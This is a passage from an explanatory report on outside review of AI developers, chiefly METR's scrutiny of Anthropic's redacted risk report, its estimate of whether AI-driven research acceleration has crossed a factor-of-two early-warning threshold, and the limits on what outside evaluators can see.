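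Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. In comments that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the risk that worried METR. This is plausible, because a detailed explanation could serve as instructions. McCandlish also cites commercial sensitivity, and readers cannot tell which passages Anthropic removed for which reason.

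METR also checked a claim in Anthropic's August risk report. The company's policy has an early-warning threshold for dramatic acceleration of its research. The public report said that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. These details come from *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), which also reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

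In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR said the threshold appeared to have been crossed, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

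Of these cases, this one comes closest to an outsider scoring a developer's claim. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but it left out the company's own doubt. The case also shows a problem with numerical thresholds. If the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3, nobody can say with confidence whether it has passed two, and a company that would rather not cross the threshold can report that it has not. Anthropic could avoid this by deciding in advance what probability that the figure is above two counts as crossing the threshold, such as one in four.

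By early November it was unclear whether METR's findings would change Anthropic's plans. McCandlish promised new safety and security measures and a report within weeks on how well the company was following its own policy. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down while his own company was speeding up. Critics can reasonably call this a contradiction. Anthropic can answer, as it did in February, that it would slow down if its competitors did too, but not alone.

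### What outsiders cannot see

Much of the evidence about acceleration came from models that the public has never used. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, while METR reported 1.9 times on the same type of measure because it included unreleased models. Someone who followed the company only through its system cards would have seen a smaller speed-up.

Outside reviewers who gain access to developers may still hold back in what they report. The nonprofit METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of several developers. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose. A reader commented under the report that, according to one of its footnotes, companies could have withdrawn at any time without anyone knowing.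 If so, a developer with something to hide could have left unnoticed, and the findings would describe only those that stayed.

Outsiders also rarely learn what happened inside a company before a decision. They know that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but not whether its safety staff had wanted to hold back earlier models and been overruled. In NASA's case, there is a public record that the chief engineer opposed the 2006 launch of Discovery. Nearly all the detailed evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish more than most developers. The three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's index may release models with little review, which would leave few documents to examine.

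An embedded evaluator could fill part of this gap without revealing trade secrets by publishing how many times a year safety staff recommended delaying, restricting or stopping a model, and how often leaders agreed. If leaders followed 3 of 20 recommendations, the review would have little power. If they followed all 20, the result would be harder to interpret, because staff may have learned to recommend only what leaders would accept. The evaluator would have to interview staff privately to find out, and METR has asked developers to allow such interviews.
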